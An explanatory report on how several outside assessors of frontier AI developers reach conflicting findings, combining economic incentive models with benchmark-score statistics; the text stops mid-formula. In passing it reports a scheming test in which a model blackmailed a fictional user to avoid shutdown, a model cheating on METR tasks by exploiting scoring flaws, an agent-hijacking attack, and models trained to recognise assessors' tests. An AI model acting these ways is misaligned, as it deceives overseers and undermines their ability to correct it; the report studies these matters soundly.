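# Multiple Third-Party Assessors of Frontier AI: How Far They Agree and How Developers Respond

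## Who assesses frontier AI systems, and how their findings can conflict

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train these models and test them before and after release. Outside bodies also test the models, grade the companies, or check whether the companies' claims are true. Any such body is an assessor in this report, whether it calls itself an evaluator, an auditor or an institute. Most of this work rests on voluntary agreements, though laws are beginning to require audits. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work.

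Several assessors may examine the same developer at once. They ask different questions, see different evidence and use different methods, so their findings can conflict. The developer then has to decide whose findings to act on.

### The kinds of assessor

Independent evaluation organisations, many of them nonprofits, run experiments on particular models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what models can do without human help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists reports on single models, broader risk assessments, and reviews of developers' self-assessments. METR partnered with Anthropic on a September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5, but produced its 2025 report on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's participation. Apollo Research studies whether a model would covertly work against its developer's intentions. ITPro's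 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names Apollo among the four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 as embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a developer with some of the access its employees have. Developers read such reports when they decide whether to release a model, and some evaluators also post them in full on their own websites.

Government institutes write mainly for governments. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests AI systems for help with chemical and biological weapons, hacking ability, autonomous action and the strength of their safeguards. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written under its earlier name, the institute declined to certify any system as safe because it thought the science was too young. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and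 Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). It also studies foreign models, and in April 2026 it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

The American centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or "SI", is the administration's term for AI. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre stopped publishing its research, and Congress began to ask why in August. It still issues guidance, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft to public comment in late November.

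Rating projects grade companies rather than models. They review what a developer has published, especially its safety framework, which states the risks the developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives findings and recommendations for each company, and concludes that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. Journalists and the public are the most likely readers of these grades. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), for example, reported that no company had scored above C+.

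A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmark operators maintain these sets and publish the scores. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models averaged about 50% accuracy and the best reached about 67%, according to Scale's figures in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale built the test with the American centre for use by government testers, and keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them in advance. Developers also read benchmark scores and often quote them when they launch models.

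Commercial auditors come from the consulting and accounting trades. They give an opinion on whether a company's claims are accurate and its practices meet a standard, and boards, customers and regulators rely on that opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a multi-institution paper of January 2026, says outsiders have no reliable way to judge these things at leading AI developers, and compares the developers unfavourably with food suppliers and companies that file accounts. The current example of a commercial auditor is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic took on in September 2026. Accenture has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

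### Target, access and method

An assessor's findings depend on its target, access and method. The target is the property or claim it judges, such as "the model cannot do X" or "the company follows its own safety framework". Access is what the assessor may see and use, which can include the public interface, unreleased versions of the model, internal records and staff. Method is the tests, settings and scoring rules the assessor uses to turn evidence into a finding. It includes the scaffold, also called a harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

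A difference in any one of these can reverse an assessor's main conclusion. Suppose a developer releases a model called Heron and claims that it cannot break into a company's network without human help. Everyone agrees beforehand that a success rate below a fifth supports the claim. Assessor A gives Heron 40 simulated break-ins through the public interface, with a simple scaffold and one attempt at each. Heron refuses 30, tries 10 and succeeds at 2. Each of the other assessors changes only one thing about A's work.

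| Assessor | What differs from A | Result | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 of 40 break-ins succeed | "Heron is no hacker" |
| B | Target: does Heron refuse to attack? | Heron agrees to attack in 10 of 40 | "Heron says yes to one hacker in four" |
| C | Access: a copy without the training to refuse | 14 of 40 succeed | "Heron can break into networks" |
| D | Method: a better scaffold, ten attempts per task | 12 of 40 succeed | "Heron can break into networks" |

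B did not even need to run a test. It could have read A's transcripts.

Actual assessors differ in all of these ways, often in several at once. Buck, a LessWrong poster who works at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, draws two distinctions about what assessors examine. The first is between generating facts and analysing evidence. METR and UK AISI generate facts when they test a model for dangerous abilities, while the Future of Life Institute analyses evidence that mostly comes from others. The second is between whether a developer is handling today's risks and whether it is on course to handle later ones. A company could deserve a good mark on only one of these.

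The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, draws a similar distinction in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It separates confirmation, where an outsider checks the developer's own tests and reasoning, from robustness work, where the outsider brings different methods. It adds a third job, supplying expertise the developer lacks, which is closer to contracting than to judging. A reviewer may honestly confirm that a developer ran its tests well even as a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, gets past the safeguards.

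Anyone who rates companies has to decide how to score what a company will not disclose. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, at first marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little about it, and Buck reports that some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result. The alternative is to guess, but then a company with unusually poor security gets a better score by disclosing little.

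Results can depend on the test method. The research institute Epoch AI changed only the scaffold around two models on a widely used programming benchmark. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that this shifted scores by up to 11 percentage points for one model and up to 15 for the other, which is easily enough to change how models rank.

### Real and apparent contradictions

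Two findings contradict each other when they concern the same claim and cannot both be true. Many findings that look opposed turn out to be compatible once their conditions are stated. Assessor A is right that the model Heron succeeds at few break-ins on a single attempt, and assessor B is also right that it agrees to a quarter of the requests. Assessor C's finding concerns the model without its refusals, which matters a great deal if a thief copies the model and removes them, but much less to someone worried about ordinary customers.

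D is different because it judged the same claim as A, through the same interface, and its twelve break-ins are hard to reconcile with "cannot". A's score still stands, but the developer's claim does not follow from it. Repeated success is much stronger evidence against a claim that a model is unable to do something than failure is for it, since a failure may only mean that the tester had poor tools or gave up early.

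Assessors' findings can also differ by chance. If D had recorded 4 successes and A had recorded 2, the difference would have been too small to support any conclusion with only 40 tasks. The word "divergence" is best kept for a difference between two assessors' findings that is larger than chance variation.

A 2025 dispute over "scheming" evaluations, which test whether a model secretly pursues aims users did not give it, involved both kinds of contradiction. Researchers at Anthropic had given models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed an affair and a plan to shut the model down, and Claude Opus 4 responded with blackmail. UK AISI then published a report criticising much of the scheming research for relying on anecdote and lacking control conditions. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the Anthropic team had deliberately closed off the model's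 other options until only blackmail remained, and its lead author defended this as a way to show people what the risk looks like.

The claim that the model blackmails under specific conditions is compatible with the claim that nothing yet shows it would do so in normal use. Much of the public quarrel came from headlines that left out those conditions. But the two sides did disagree about method. It is doubtful how much an experiment without a control condition can reveal about a model's tendencies, and the two sides did not settle that question by stating their claims more carefully.

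### What assessors compete for

Assessors are only loosely rivals because few of them sell the same service to the same buyer, but they do compete for access, funding, attention, and the authority to define a good assessment.

Access matters most, because developers grant it and can limit it. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release and received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a hostile reading of AEF-1, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's motive to soften its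 first report in the hope of being invited back. This pressure varies among evaluators, and Buck says that Redwood could survive losing its official ties to developers.

A developer that can choose among assessors can also practise assessor shopping, which means picking the most favourable assessor or the most favourable result to show. Who pays for assessments also matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests run by companies or by vendors they choose. This describes much of the field but is overstated, given METR's work on DeepSeek and Qwen. Public money is scarce too. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and the Associated Press notes that OpenAI has lobbied for it to get more. That lobbying may be public-spirited,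 but it could still make the centre reluctant to antagonise a company it assesses.

Competition for attention favours simple results. A letter grade is short enough for a radio bulletin, unlike CAISI's 21-page assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which includes an appendix on item response theory.

No single body has the authority to set standards yet, and several are competing for it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1. Developers have the Frontier Model Forum's report, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the company's own recommendations for the people who test its models. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a network of ten government institutes finished its first guidance in July. NIST's draft followed in November.

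Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, use the term "framework authority" for the power to decide what counts as harm, which metrics apply and how to analyse the results. They distinguish it from control over computing power, data, funding and access to models. In the African projects and international exercises they studied, assessors who designed an evaluation without controlling those resources were at most partly independent.

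### What developers do with the findings

Three questions apply to any organisation with several assessors. Did the assessors share a target? Did they agree? And what did the organisation do?

The last question, how developers respond, has three parts. The first is where a developer puts its effort, because it has a limited number of skilled people and preparing for an outside test takes their time away from hazards that no outsider measures. The second is ownership of quality, which means that the developer's own staff treat safety as their job, with their own goals and checks, and not as something they do for an assessor. The third is how the developer handles the findings, which it can fix, dispute or withhold.

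Examples of all three exist. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. By combining them with an attack that hijacks the agent, CAISI's team could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says this outside testing led to real security improvements, though that is the company's own account. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind disputed findings during the quarrel over scheming, writing that most papers on the subject skip basic scientific rigour. Withholding is harder to observe. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an agreement's exit clause can let a developer keep adverse findings from the public, who then learn only that a review took place. It also notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report left out some supporting context without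 marking every omission.

There is little systematic evidence, and the best attempt so far to gather it is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors. The paper reviewed 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 1,120 findings, of which 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Governments took up 40 of 211 adverse findings in some form, and took binding action in only one case.

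The 86% would include any case in which a company repaired a fault quietly or without crediting the assessor, so it does not measure how often developers ignored a warning. The true rate of repair could be much higher, but nobody can determine it from public documents. Those documents show even less about effort and ownership. The better evidence on these comes from hospitals and industrial pollution, two older fields where researchers could measure what the assessed organisations did as well as what they announced.

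## How several assessors change where a developer puts its effort

Economists model this kind of problem with a principal, who wants some work done, and an agent, who does it out of the principal's sight. In multitasking models, the agent has several jobs and the principal can measure only some of them. In common agency models, the agent has several principals who want different things. Both situations apply to a developer with several assessors.

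The fit is imperfect in one respect, because assessors don't usually pay developers. A "reward" here means whatever a developer gains from a good finding, such as customers, favourable press or government approval for a release.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the debate over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

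In the model, the agent adds effort to each task until the next unit would cost more than it earns. The result depends on whether the tasks are substitutes or complements. Tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the cost of effort on the other, as when the same few people must do both, and complements if it lowers that cost.

Suppose there are two tasks and the principal can measure only task 1. The best reward per unit of measured performance is then

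$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value to the principal of one more unit of effort on each task. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how fast the cost of each task rises as the agent does more of it, and $C_{12}$ is how much the cost of one task rises with effort on the other. $r$ is the agent's dislike of risk, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the measurement.

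The denominator reflects an older idea, that the reward should be weak when the measure is noisy. The numerator reflects the effect of multitasking. If the tasks are substitutes, $C_{12}$ is positive, and the best reward for task 1 shrinks as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable, even when task 1 is measured perfectly. The best reward can be negative, in which case the principal would want to discourage work that is useful in itself.

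Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case is a home renovation. The homeowner can easily tell whether the contractor finishes on time, but can't measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If the contractor can move effort freely between the two, any bonus for finishing on time takes all the effort away from detail, so the best contract is a fixed fee. The contractor still does some work for a fixed fee because the model assumes people enjoy a certain amount of work.

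The paper also cites real contracts to support its model. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. The model can explain this difference because a manager on commission might neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that belongs to someone else. But this is a weak test of the model, since other theories could explain the same contracts.

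### A worked example with two assessors

Suppose a developer can do three kinds of safety work. Effort $t_1$ goes into safeguards against hacking, which assessor A measures, and $t_2$ into safeguards against biological misuse, which assessor B measures. Effort $t_3$ goes into checking how the company uses its own unreleased models. No outsider measures that, but the staff care about it and value it at 0.6 per unit. Each assessor rewards its target at 1 per unit. No effort can be negative, and the total cost is

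$$\tfrac{1}{2}(t_1^2+t_2^2+t_3^2) + 0.5\,(t_1t_2+t_1t_3+t_2t_3)$$

The second part of the cost makes the three efforts substitutes. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of any developer's costs.

With no assessor, the staff work on $t_3$ until the next unit costs 0.6, which happens at $t_3 = 0.6$. With only A, the developer's effort satisfies $t_1 + 0.5t_3 = 1$ for the measured work and $t_3 + 0.5t_1 = 0.6$ for the unmeasured work, which gives $t_1 = 0.93$ and $t_3 = 0.13$. With both assessors, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are 0.67 each. The first unit of $t_3$ would then cost $0.5 \times (0.67 + 0.67) = 0.67$, more than the 0.6 that the staff think it is worth, so they do no work on $t_3$.

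| Assessors | Hacking safeguards ($t_1$) | Biological safeguards ($t_2$) | Unmeasured work ($t_3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A alone | 0.93 | 0 | 0.13 |
| A and B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

Total measured effort rises from 0.93 to 1.33 when B joins A. But the developer puts less effort into each assessor's target than it would if that assessor were the only one, and it stops doing unmeasured work.

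The unmeasured work stops completely only under some assumed values. If the staff valued it at 0.8, they would still do 0.2 units of it with both assessors present. It falls at all because of substitution, meaning that effort on one task makes effort on the others harder. Without that effect, $t_3$ would stay at 0.6 however many assessors there were.

If the efforts were complements, adding assessors would increase the unmeasured work. Changing the 0.5 in the cost to −0.2 gives $t_3 = 0.67$ with no assessor, 0.94 with A and 1.22 with both. Some safety work is probably like this. For example, a good system for recording what models do would help a developer prepare for a hacking test and notice problems that no assessor had asked about. Staff time is different, because time spent preparing for outside tests is not available for other safety work. A developer's safety work is likely to contain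 both kinds, and which one dominates is an empirical question.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. A developer could do this by having one team deal with assessors and another work on everything the assessors miss. The two teams would still compete for computing power and senior managers' attention, so the separation would only be partial.

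### Several principals with one agent

The two assessors in the example never talk to each other. Suppose A wants to get back to 0.93 units of work on its target. If B leaves its reward unchanged, A can do this by raising its own reward to 1.2, which cuts the work on B's target from 0.67 units to 0.53. If both want 0.93 units, each must raise its reward to 1.4, and the unmeasured work stays at zero. If they instead agreed to halve their rewards to 0.5, each would get only 0.2 units, but the staff would do 0.4 units of unmeasured work. Whether that is better depends on how much the unmeasured work is worth, which neither assessor has a reason to find out.

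The general theory comes from *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986), which covers any agent whose choice affects several principals with conflicting preferences. One of its examples is a firm that answers to several government agencies, each with a narrow mandate. In the model, the principals announce their rewards simultaneously and without cooperating. They can see the outcome but not the agent's action.

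The agent cares only about the sum of the rewards, so any principal can cancel what the others have offered and substitute its own scheme. Rewards are therefore stable only when no principal would gain by changing the total. Bernheim and Whinston show that the principals then get the resulting action at the lowest possible cost, but that it is often not the action they would have chosen together.

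In the standard version of the model, uncoordinated principals do as well as cooperating ones in three situations: the agent already prefers the action that is best for the principals jointly, the agent doesn't mind which action it takes, or the agent is indifferent to risk. None of these describes a developer very well. Outside these situations, and with some further conditions on costs, the principals also free-ride on each other. With $J$ principals, each weighs only $1/J$ of the gain from more effort against the full cost of encouraging it, so the agent does too little. The worked example leaves out this free-riding because it fixes the rewards in advance.

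One proposed remedy is an intermediary who takes offers from the principals and makes a single offer to the agent. This works only if the principals can't also deal with the agent directly. Assessors that pooled their demands this way would lose much of the benefit if each kept negotiating privately with the developer.

*Common Agency and Coordination*, by Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, separate principals lead the agent to an efficient action, meaning that no participant could do better without another doing worse. But the model assumes complete information, and that each principal's offers reflect what each action is worth to it. AI assessors can rarely see what a developer's staff spend their time on. An outcome can also be efficient for the participants and bad for everyone else, and in the worked example nobody outside the company presses for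 $t_3$.

### Opposed targets

So far A and B have wanted different things that a developer could in principle supply together. But sometimes one assessor wants more of a behaviour that another wants less of. Suppose that A cares about usefulness and marks a model down for refusing borderline questions about pathogens, while B cares about misuse and marks it down for answering them. If each additional answer benefits the developer by $a$ through A's assessment and harms it by $b$ through B's, the developer's net incentive to answer is $a - b$.

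If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.8, both pressures are strong but the net push towards answering is only 0.2. If they are equal, the developer does what it would have done with no assessors, except that it has had to prepare for two. Bernheim and Whinston similarly show that when principals' gains and losses cancel exactly, the agent takes whichever action is cheapest to induce. Dixit and other economists have used the same reasoning to explain why public bodies that answer to several authorities often have weak incentives.

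The cancellation requires both assessors to judge the same behaviour. If A tests the model on harmless questions and B tests it on harmful ones, a developer can satisfy both by training the model to tell harmless questions from harmful ones, which is a real improvement. But it could also satisfy both by training the model to recognise each assessor's test.

The subtraction also requires rewards that rise and fall smoothly, but many assessments have a pass mark instead. If A passes only models that answer at least 70% of the borderline questions and B passes only those that answer at most 40%, no model can pass both, and the developer has to choose which assessment to fail.

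### What several assessors can add

The example also shows why one assessor may not be enough. When A was the only assessor, the developer did nothing about biological misuse. Adding B raised its effort on that risk from 0 to 0.67, which could easily be worth the loss elsewhere if biological misuse is the greater danger.

A third assessor, C, could measure the neglected $t_3$ and reward it at 1 per unit. The result depends heavily on whether the staff keep their own motivation. If they still value the work at 0.6, the two motives add up to 1.6, and $t_3$ rises to 1.4 while the other two efforts fall to 0.2 each. If C's reward replaces their own motivation, all three efforts settle at 0.5, and $t_3$ is lower than it was with no assessors. Economists call this replacement crowding out, and there is evidence from hospitals on how often it happens.

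Several assessors can also make any one of them harder to game. A developer might tune a model to do well on A's hacking tasks without making it much safer. That tuning will help less on another assessor's tasks that measure the same thing, and a large gap between the two results will make people ask why. For this to work, the assessors only have to read each other's reports, without any formal agreement. Averaging two measurements with independent errors also reduces noise, which justifies a stronger reward in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula.

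Assessors cover more when they test for different things, but they can check each other only where their tests overlap. A hacking test, for example, gives little evidence about whether a developer gamed a biology test.

The checks also need independent evidence. Fortune's *B-schools' love-hate relationship with rankings* (2014) retells a story about Thomas Brennan, a former chief justice of Michigan's supreme court, who asked roughly 100 lawyers to rank ten law schools. They put Penn State's around the middle, although Penn State had no law school then. A second ranking based on the same lawyers' impressions would have agreed with the first and been just as wrong. Every additional assessor also takes up a developer's time, whatever its reward. Fortune describes how the number of rankings has caused widespread fatigue at business schools and seriously drained their time and resources.

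Principals may be able to design rewards so that the agent treats separate tasks as complements. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes contingent monitoring, in which the result on one task affects whether anyone inspects another. Under this scheme, the principals' incentives reinforce each other if the agent's risk aversion falls quickly enough as it grows richer. That condition is demanding and would be hard to verify for a company.

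### How organisations reshape themselves around rankings

In all of these models, the agent's preferences are fixed. In the worked example, the staff value unmeasured work at 0.6 before the assessors arrive and would still value it at 0.6 ten years later. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder give reasons to doubt that preferences stay fixed in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), a study of American law schools and the *U.S. News* rankings. Reactivity is the tendency of people to change their behaviour because someone is observing or measuring them.

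Espeland and Sauder describe two ways this happens. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a small and perhaps meaningless difference in rank affects where good students apply, and the schools then really become different. The other is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of a single quantity. Once a school has a number, people can easily compare it with other schools and forget what the formula leaves out.

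The law schools directed more scholarship money to applicants with high admission test scores, which counted in the ranking, and less to applicants in need. Careers staff spent time chasing graduates for employment data when they could have been advising students. Some schools moved students with weak scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking formula didn't count. Multitasking theory would predict much of this, but not that administrators would gradually come to see the ranking as part of what a good law school was.

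In the worked example, that would lower the 0.6. If it fell to 0.5, assessor A alone would end the unmeasured work. A would still have an effect after leaving, because the staff would return to 0.5 units instead of 0.6.

Law schools had one dominant ranking, whereas business schools had several. In *Strength in Numbers*, Sauder and Espeland (2006) argue that having several rankings has advantages because no single one has as much power over a school. More recent research on business schools by Moos supports this. GMAC's *3 things your school should do to perform best across rankings*, which summarises the research for schools, reports that programmes absent from as many as three major rankings still attracted strong interest from students if they did well elsewhere, even when the schools were less famous. However, according to Poets&Quants' *In the Rankings Game B-Schools Can Lose by Gaining,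 Gain by Losing* (2026), Moos notes that a good result can attract a larger and more demanding audience, which may then judge the school harshly.

Moos measured students' interest rather than teaching quality, so the finding doesn't show whether the schools used their freedom well. A school can ignore a ranking because its formula is poor or because the school would do badly in it. GMAC advises that a gap may be entirely acceptable when a ranking requires more data than it is worth. A developer could follow the same advice with a voluntary assessment, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the developer was protecting its staff's time or assessor shopping.

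## One model, several scores

Real assessors can give the same model very different scores on the same benchmark, unlike the assessors in the worked example, who could measure their targets exactly. Often a single setting explains the difference, and often nobody has published it.

### Gaps with a known cause

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games that come without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation gave OpenAI's newest model two scores on the same day, changing only the harness. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI to decide which parts of a long session the model can still see.

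ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score for comparing Astra with other models, which makes sense because the other models ran in the same harness. But someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's features would learn more from the 99.9% score. The 37-point gap doesn't mean that either test was wrong, and it can't come from bias or unequal access, because one organisation ran both tests.

METR also gave one model several results when it measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The results depended on how METR scored cheating, which means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, about 71 hours when it left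 them out, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

The longest of these horizons is about 24 times the shortest. A cheated task is useless to a customer, so it should count as a failure. It's less clear how someone worried about dangerous abilities should count it, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and cheating can itself take skill. The two longer figures are also doubtful because METR had said in May that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it described the June figures as not robust. The safest reading is that Sol cheated often enough that the result depends mostly on how cheating is scored.

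Scores can change just as much when the scaffold changes. CORE-Bench Hard asks a model to reproduce the results of published research using the original code and data. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 77.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and 42.2% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% in Claude Code and 51.1% in CORE-Agent. The newer model is therefore far ahead in Claude Code but slightly behind in CORE-Agent.

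In other cases the assessors also have different interests. Both a rival developer and an independent tester have scored GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A rival benefits from a low score, and can get one without dishonesty by spending less time on a scaffold that suits someone else's model. Even a neutral assessor may not put the same effort into every model. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, notes that METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in their main paper on time horizons, and did less for the rest. A gap between the two testers' scores for Astra would be evidence of bias only if both had used the same scaffold, with the same limits on time and attempts.

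### Telling a gap from chance

Suppose that one assessor finds a model solves 48 of 100 tasks and another finds it solves 62 of 100. If each assessor drew its own tasks at random from the same large pool, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 0.52}{100}+\frac{0.62\times 0.38}{100}} = 0.070$$

or 7.0 percentage points. This is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. The actual gap of 14 points is 2.0 standard errors, usually written $z = 2.0$. Chance would produce a gap at least that large a little less than 5% of the time, so by the usual convention this just counts as divergence. With 50 tasks each and the same percentages, $z$ would be only 1.4.

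Assessors who use a public benchmark usually run the same tasks, which changes the calculation. If the tasks happen to be hard, both scores fall together, so that part of the luck cancels out. What matters then is how many tasks the model solved for one assessor and not for the other. Call these $b$ (solved only for the assessor with 48) and $c$ (solved only for the assessor with 62). With $n$ tasks, the standard error of the gap is

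$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

The totals are 48 and 62 in every row of this table, but the strength of the evidence differs:

| Solved only for the assessor with 48 | Solved only for the assessor with 62 | Standard error (points) | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 18 | 32 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 44 | 8.5 | 1.6 |

The middle row is roughly what we would expect if success with one assessor were unrelated to success with the other. In practice, a task that is hard in one setup tends to be hard in the other, which is closer to the top row. Treating shared tasks as independent samples therefore usually understates the evidence for divergence. Readers can tell which row applies only if the assessors publish results for each task, because the totals are the same in all three rows.

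The formulas also assume that the tasks are independent. If ten of them use the same piece of software, the model may pass or fail all ten together, and 100 tasks then provide less information than 100 independent ones would. Repeated attempts at one task have the same problem. Starace dealt with this by resampling the questions at random 5,000 times, keeping all the attempts at each question together across the scaffolds, and using the spread of the resulting gaps as the margin of error.

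CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks, so Opus 4.5 solved 35 of them in Claude Code and 19 in CORE-Agent. Even if we treat these as independent samples, $z$ is 3.7, so chance is a very poor explanation for the gap. Opus 4.1's two scores are only four tasks apart, which gives a $z$ of 0.8. Batzner and colleagues conclude that Claude Code raised accuracy for one model and lowered it for the other, but only the rise is well supported. Opus 4.1's lead over the newer Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent is also only four tasks.

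A large $z$ means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between two scores, but it doesn't show which assessor is right. Making many comparisons also tends to produce some false alarms. If 166 models each had two scores that differed only by luck, about eight pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level.

### How often scores diverge

The examples so far are striking, so they are a poor guide to how common such gaps are. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathers 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It flags a divergence when scores for the same model differ by more than 5% of the scale, or five points on a 0-to-100 scale.

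Their most detailed example is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The collection has MMLU-Pro scores for 401 models. Two or more organisations scored 166 of these models (41.4%), and their scores differed by more than the threshold for only 6 of them.

That is a lot of agreement, but the five-point threshold is loose for this benchmark. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.3 points. A three-point gap would almost certainly be real, but the method would not count it. On a benchmark with 45 tasks, five points is little more than two tasks, so a gap of that size is almost no evidence of a real difference. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold ignores sampling error. They count 6 gaps above it, but the number of real gaps is probably higher.

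Some of the agreement may also come from organisations publishing the same test run, because the collection includes sites that gather scores from elsewhere.

In one example, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2, while the nonprofit Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models, in which case their findings don't conflict.

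Readers usually can't check explanations like this, because 98% of the MMLU-Pro results (4,975 of 5,079) are missing the temperature (which controls how random the model's word choice is), the maximum answer length, or both.

A general rate of divergence is harder to get from the collection. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party has reported a score. Among the rest, Reuel and colleagues find divergence in 7.2% of pairs, but also in 94 of 181 "multi-organization metric groups" (51.9%). They present the two rates as equivalent, although the rates evidently count different things. The 181 groups also can't include the MMLU-Pro models on the same basis, because those 166 models, with 6 divergences, would leave only 15 other groups and so allow at most 21 divergences in total. The MMLU-Pro finding is much firmer than either general rate.

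Batzner and colleagues took a more direct approach by rerunning old tests from HELM, a set of language-model tests from Stanford with public records, and comparing the results item by item. They reran three small models from 2023 (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 benchmarks, which made 42 comparisons. For each comparison, they matched the questions by their text and correct answer, then checked whether the old and new scores were equal. They could match 39 of the 42.

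The three failures all came from Entity-Matching, a test of whether two product listings describe the same item. The original testers and the new ones had each drawn 1,000 examples from the same dataset, using the same procedure and random seed, and had numbered them the same way. But no example appeared in both sets, because an update to pandas, a common data-processing library, had changed the order of the rows before the random draw. Anyone who matched the results by question number would have compared answers to different questions without noticing.

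The largest gap among the other 39 had an equally mundane cause. Pythia's official score on a reasoning test was zero because each of its answers started with a line break, which the testing software treated as the signal to stop, leaving nothing to score. The rerun used different software to run the model, kept the answers and gave low scores above zero. The official zero is therefore no evidence about Pythia's ability to reason.

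On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the item scores matched for all three models. Here the likely explanation is chance, because the recipe tells the model to choose its words with some randomness. If a model has probability $p$ of getting an item right on any one run, two runs agree on that item with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

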